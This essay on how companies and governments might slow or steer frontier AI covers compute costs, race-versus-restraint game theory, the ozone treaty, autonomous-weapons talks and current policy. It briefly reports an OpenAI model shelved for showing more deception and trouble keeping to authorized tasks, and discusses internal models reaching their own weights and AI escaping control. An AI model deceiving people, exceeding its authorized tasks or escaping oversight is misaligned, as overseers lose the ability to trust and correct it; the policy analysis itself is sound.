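The developers of a new AI model have the quickest control over it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shown more deception and more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

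This is a real case of restraint, since OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product in a very competitive market. By the test that separates steering from friction, the company was steering, because it acted within weeks, without a law or a treaty, and for reasons that depended on how the model behaved. But the cost was modest because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that expects to fix a problem in a month or two loses little by waiting. Nobody has yet seen what a leading company would do if the fix took two years while its rivals went on selling.

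A company can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Sastry and colleagues warned that models used only inside a company could pose worse risks than released ones, because they may have easier access to private code and to their own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### How falling costs wear the levers out

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs one dollar today would cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

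The price of achieving a given test score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower average decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. Falling prices may overstate technical progress, because AI companies have been selling some services at a loss. Real work also requires retries and human checks, which test scores leave out and which are probably not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

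These figures all measure the cost of running a trained model. The cost of training a leading model is rising about 3.5-fold a year, because developers keep using more compute to reach new abilities. That expense keeps the most advanced work in a few enormous buildings, where governments can find it. But once an ability exists, the falling cost of running models makes it available to more and more people on ordinary equipment. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best freely available models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading ones.

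Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. If the cost of a given score falls 13-fold in a year, the remaining tenfold must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. An export control does little to stop the first two, because someone with old chips can also run a smaller model.

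Falling costs weaken fixed thresholds the most. Suppose that a harmful project needs $10 million of computing today, and that cloud companies must report any customer who spends more than $1 million. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the project will cost about $770,000 after one year, and nobody will have to report it. After two years it will cost $59,000. Even at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, the cost will fall below the threshold in the second year.

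Laws usually set their thresholds by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a Californian law of 2025 uses 10^26. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) goes further and proposes hard limits on both training compute and the speed at which models run. Fixed thresholds become outdated in two ways. First, training compute grows. If it grows fivefold a year, a developer whose largest model is at 10^25 today will pass 10^26 in about 17 months, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional models soon covers many. Second, better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^25 in two years, and a model with that ability could be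 trained without reaching the Californian threshold.

Regulators can revise a threshold, as the European Commission has the power to do, or tie it to a quantity that changes over time. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. Such a cap would rise as American compute grew, but it would limit only the ratio between the two countries, and both could go on building more powerful systems. It would therefore help someone who fears China taking the lead much more than someone who fears the systems themselves.

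Levers over compute can therefore delay AI at the frontier, where the newest abilities appear, but they stop working on each ability within a few years. Most of them change the speed of AI or people's access to it. Allocating compute would change AI's direction most directly, and Sastry and colleagues suggested it, but governments have made less use of this lever, which could include reserving public supercomputers for medicine or for defending software.

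| Lever | Holder | What it changes | How quickly it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of EUV machines | The Dutch government, under American pressure | Access, and speed in China | Over years | China builds its own machines or gets more out of older ones |
| Chip exports | The US government | Access, and speed in China | Within months | Smuggling, rented chips, distillation, Chinese substitutes or a change of policy |
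| Exports of AI technology | The Chinese government | Access | Within months of a final list | Developers have already published the methods |
| Permits and grid connections | Local councils, states and grid operators | Speed and location | Months to years | Developers build elsewhere |
| Finance | Lenders and shareholders, with no one in charge | Speed | Days to months | Confidence returns, or the richest companies buy up the rest |
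| Withholding a model | The company that trained it | Access, and sometimes direction | Immediately | Rivals release theirs, or the company keeps using it internally |
| Training thresholds | Legislatures and regulators | Direction and speed | Years to pass, then at once | Better methods bring the same ability below the threshold |
| Allocating public compute | Governments that own or rent it | Direction | A year or more | Private companies have far more |

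## Can states agree, and act in time?

At least the United States and China would have to act together to slow or redirect the most advanced AI everywhere. The United States can keep chips from China, and OpenAI can keep a model from its customers, but neither can make every other leading developer stop. Barnett and colleagues expect rivals to keep racing because each fears the other's lead. Kulveit thinks rivals could learn to coordinate. Even if he is right, they would have to coordinate much faster than usual, since states often take a decade or more to write a treaty.

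### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. People can easily change a technology early on, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is part of daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would have cost very little around 1930, when manufacturers began using them in refrigerators. But nobody had a reason to ban them, because they were safer than the poisonous or flammable gases they replaced. By the time chemists discovered the danger in the 1970s, factories around the world used CFCs to make spray cans, foam and air conditioners. Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct.

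AI only partly fits the dilemma, because many people have described its possible dangers in advance. But they disagree about how likely those dangers are, so governments have warnings without the kind of proof that usually moves them to act.

### Two games

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back. A number shows how much a state values each outcome. The two games below differ only in the value a state gets from racing while the other holds back.

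| A state's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the first game | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in the second game | 3 | 2 |

In the first game, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). So both states race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and trust does not solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

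In the second game, racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the state fears losing control of an AI that it built in a hurry. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. This is a *trust dilemma*. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when:

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

Inspection can turn the first game into the second. Suppose inspectors catch a lone racer two times in three, early enough for the other state to start racing too, so that both get 2. A lone racer then gets 5 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 3. Inspection also protects the honest state, which now gets an average of 1.3 instead of 0 when its rival cheats. A state therefore needs less trust to hold back, and should do so if *p* is above 40%.

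Penalties reduce the share of cheats that inspectors have to catch. If other countries cut off a cheat's supply of chips, and it loses a further 1 as a result, inspectors need to catch only half of all cheats to bring the average down to 3.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing secrets that an enemy could use. Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on this research in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think a project to build superintelligence would be fairly easy to monitor, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could train such a system with much less computing power or across scattered sites.

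### Beliefs decide which game it is

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that states care about being ahead of their rivals, and that they see defeat by a rival as an immediate danger but loss of control over AI as a future one.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and a rival who saw it coming might attack before it was finished. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both hold back. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and racing alone only 2, so a state should hold back even if it thinks there is just a 12% chance that its rival will too. This result depends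 heavily on the numbers they chose.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, fit both games into one model. The first country to build artificial general intelligence gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either country rushes, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A cautious country still has a probability *x* of beating one that rushes. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

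(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter, a leader who rushes alone can expect to gain 2. Leaders who estimate the shared loss at 1 will rush, while those who estimate it at 3 will hold back if they trust their rival to hold back too.

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be for mutual restraint to be stable. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance is enough. If it would be just as bad as winning would be good, the chance has to be above 50%. One reader objected that leaders might accept more risk than this if they expected AI to save them from dying of old age.

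In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add that the leader and the follower face different choices. Suppose that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By their equations, two evenly matched states can sustain a pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced. If one state is far ahead, it has little to lose by pausing, but the follower will join the pause only if a catastrophe looks at least 4.2 times as bad, because racing is its best chance of winning.

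Both states therefore have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does. A government that fears AI but thinks its rival doesn't should expect the rival to race, and will race too.

### How long a pause could last

An agreement that works at first may stop working later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it learns mostly from the leader's work and has less to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that cheated could make the same progress faster. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months.

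The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but the mechanism suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited the installation of new chips.

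### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Because chlorine isn't used up when it destroys ozone, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland took their warning to politicians and journalists as well as to other scientists, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

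The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, according to EBSCO, but other uses continued to grow. In March 1985 a group of countries signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research but making no commitment to cut production. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring, a larger loss than any model had predicted.

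In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told the US Congress that year that there was no imminent crisis. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work when further regulation seemed unlikely. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found that ozone was also thinning outside Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then the treaty had created a market for substitutes, and DuPont was well placed to sell them.

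The treaty also reduced what a country could gain by staying out. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped buying products that contained them. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch away from CFCs, and the poorer countries got ten extra years to do so. The OECD counts the trade restrictions, the fund and a procedure for tightening the limits among the treaty's main innovations. Members soon used that procedure when new data showed worse damage than expected. In 1990 they agreed to end production of CFCs altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

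Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. According to projections in the reference article *Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 across much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. IISD credits the agreements with preventing two million cases of skin cancer a year. There has been cheating, but air measurements can reveal it. In 2018 scientists found unexplained emissions of a banned CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards.

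The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that nearly all the world's governments can act together to stop a profitable technology. The treaty came 13 years after the warning about CFCs, and rich countries took another nine to end production, even though a few companies made most of them, substitutes were affordable and no army depended on CFCs. AI also has few leading developers, but nobody has a substitute for its military uses.

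### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In November 2013, the members of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons agreed to start discussing them. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules.

The new UN mandate on killer robots gives experts two years to draft a text and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them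 could have blocked the plan.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that countries had failed to agree to negotiate one. Both are right, but armies already use weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine and elsewhere, so every year of talks gives them more reason to keep those weapons.

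Supporters could write a treaty without the countries that object. More than 120 states did this with landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries near Russia have since left because they feared an attack. Such a treaty can change what many armies do, but it would do little to restrain the most advanced AI, because the countries that build it are the most likely to refuse.

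### What governments have done about AI

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, while 8% think development is too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither figure shows what people would give up to slow AI down, or whether their concern would change their vote.

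In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules. The bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators and calls for the United States to seek similar bans abroad. Its definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and some models already on sale might qualify.

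The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats did well in November's midterm elections, but President Donald Trump could still veto the bill. He has called fears about AI "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. An order he signed in June lets developers share models with the government before release but doesn't require them to (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

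Britain takes the opposite view. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it at a summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a similar compact at the G20 a year earlier (Telegraph India, *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*).

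China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

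| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it requires now |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Statement by 28 countries, including the United States and China | Nothing enforceable |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Nothing |
| China's planned AI legislation | Announced | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before Congress | Nothing |
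| US order of June 2026 | In force | Nothing, because sharing models is voluntary |
| European Union's AI Act and California's law of 2025 | Binding | Developers of the largest models must manage serious risks and report serious incidents |

None of the binding rules, and no treaty, limits how capable a model may become. Statements matter mainly as evidence of what governments believe. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that part of China's leadership sees the situation as the second game, in which restraint can be stable. But a country that is behind has reason to want the country ahead to pause, whether or not it would pause itself, so American officials may not take the essay at face value. The American position is a bigger obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

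### How fast AI is moving

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines "led" as being able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

The estimate is rough because AI systems rated work that AI had done, and companies have no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even so, a change this large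 in six months is very quick compared with any treaty.

Another measure is the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone, which has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If that continues, AI will handle tasks eight times as long by the Manchester summit and about 64 times as long by the end of 2028, when the text on autonomous weapons is due. Governments have more time to regulate AI in hospitals and courts, because adoption there is slow, but little time to deal with developments inside the laboratories.

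### Could AI speed up governments too?

AI might also help governments keep up. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But Britain's business department evaluated the same assistant and found no solid evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. In 2025 a government AI tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish public consultation into themes, with results very close to those of officials. These trials used much weaker models than today's, and they measured office work, which is only a small part of what makes governments slow.

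How much AI could help depends on the cause of the delay. On ozone, governments waited largely for evidence and substitutes, and AI could help scientists find both sooner. AI could also make inspection cheaper, which in Gan's model would let a pause last longer. Diplomats can draft a treaty in weeks, but in the talks on autonomous weapons, powerful states did not want to be bound by one, and drafting it faster with AI would not have changed their minds.

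States can move quickly once they want an agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had negotiated over nuclear tests for almost four years when the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to war in October 1962. The following July they agreed on a partial ban in less than two weeks. They banned the kinds of tests that each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China refused to sign, and the arms race continued with underground tests. An AI disaster might change minds as quickly, but governments cannot count on one that frightens rivals into cooperating and still leaves them time to act.
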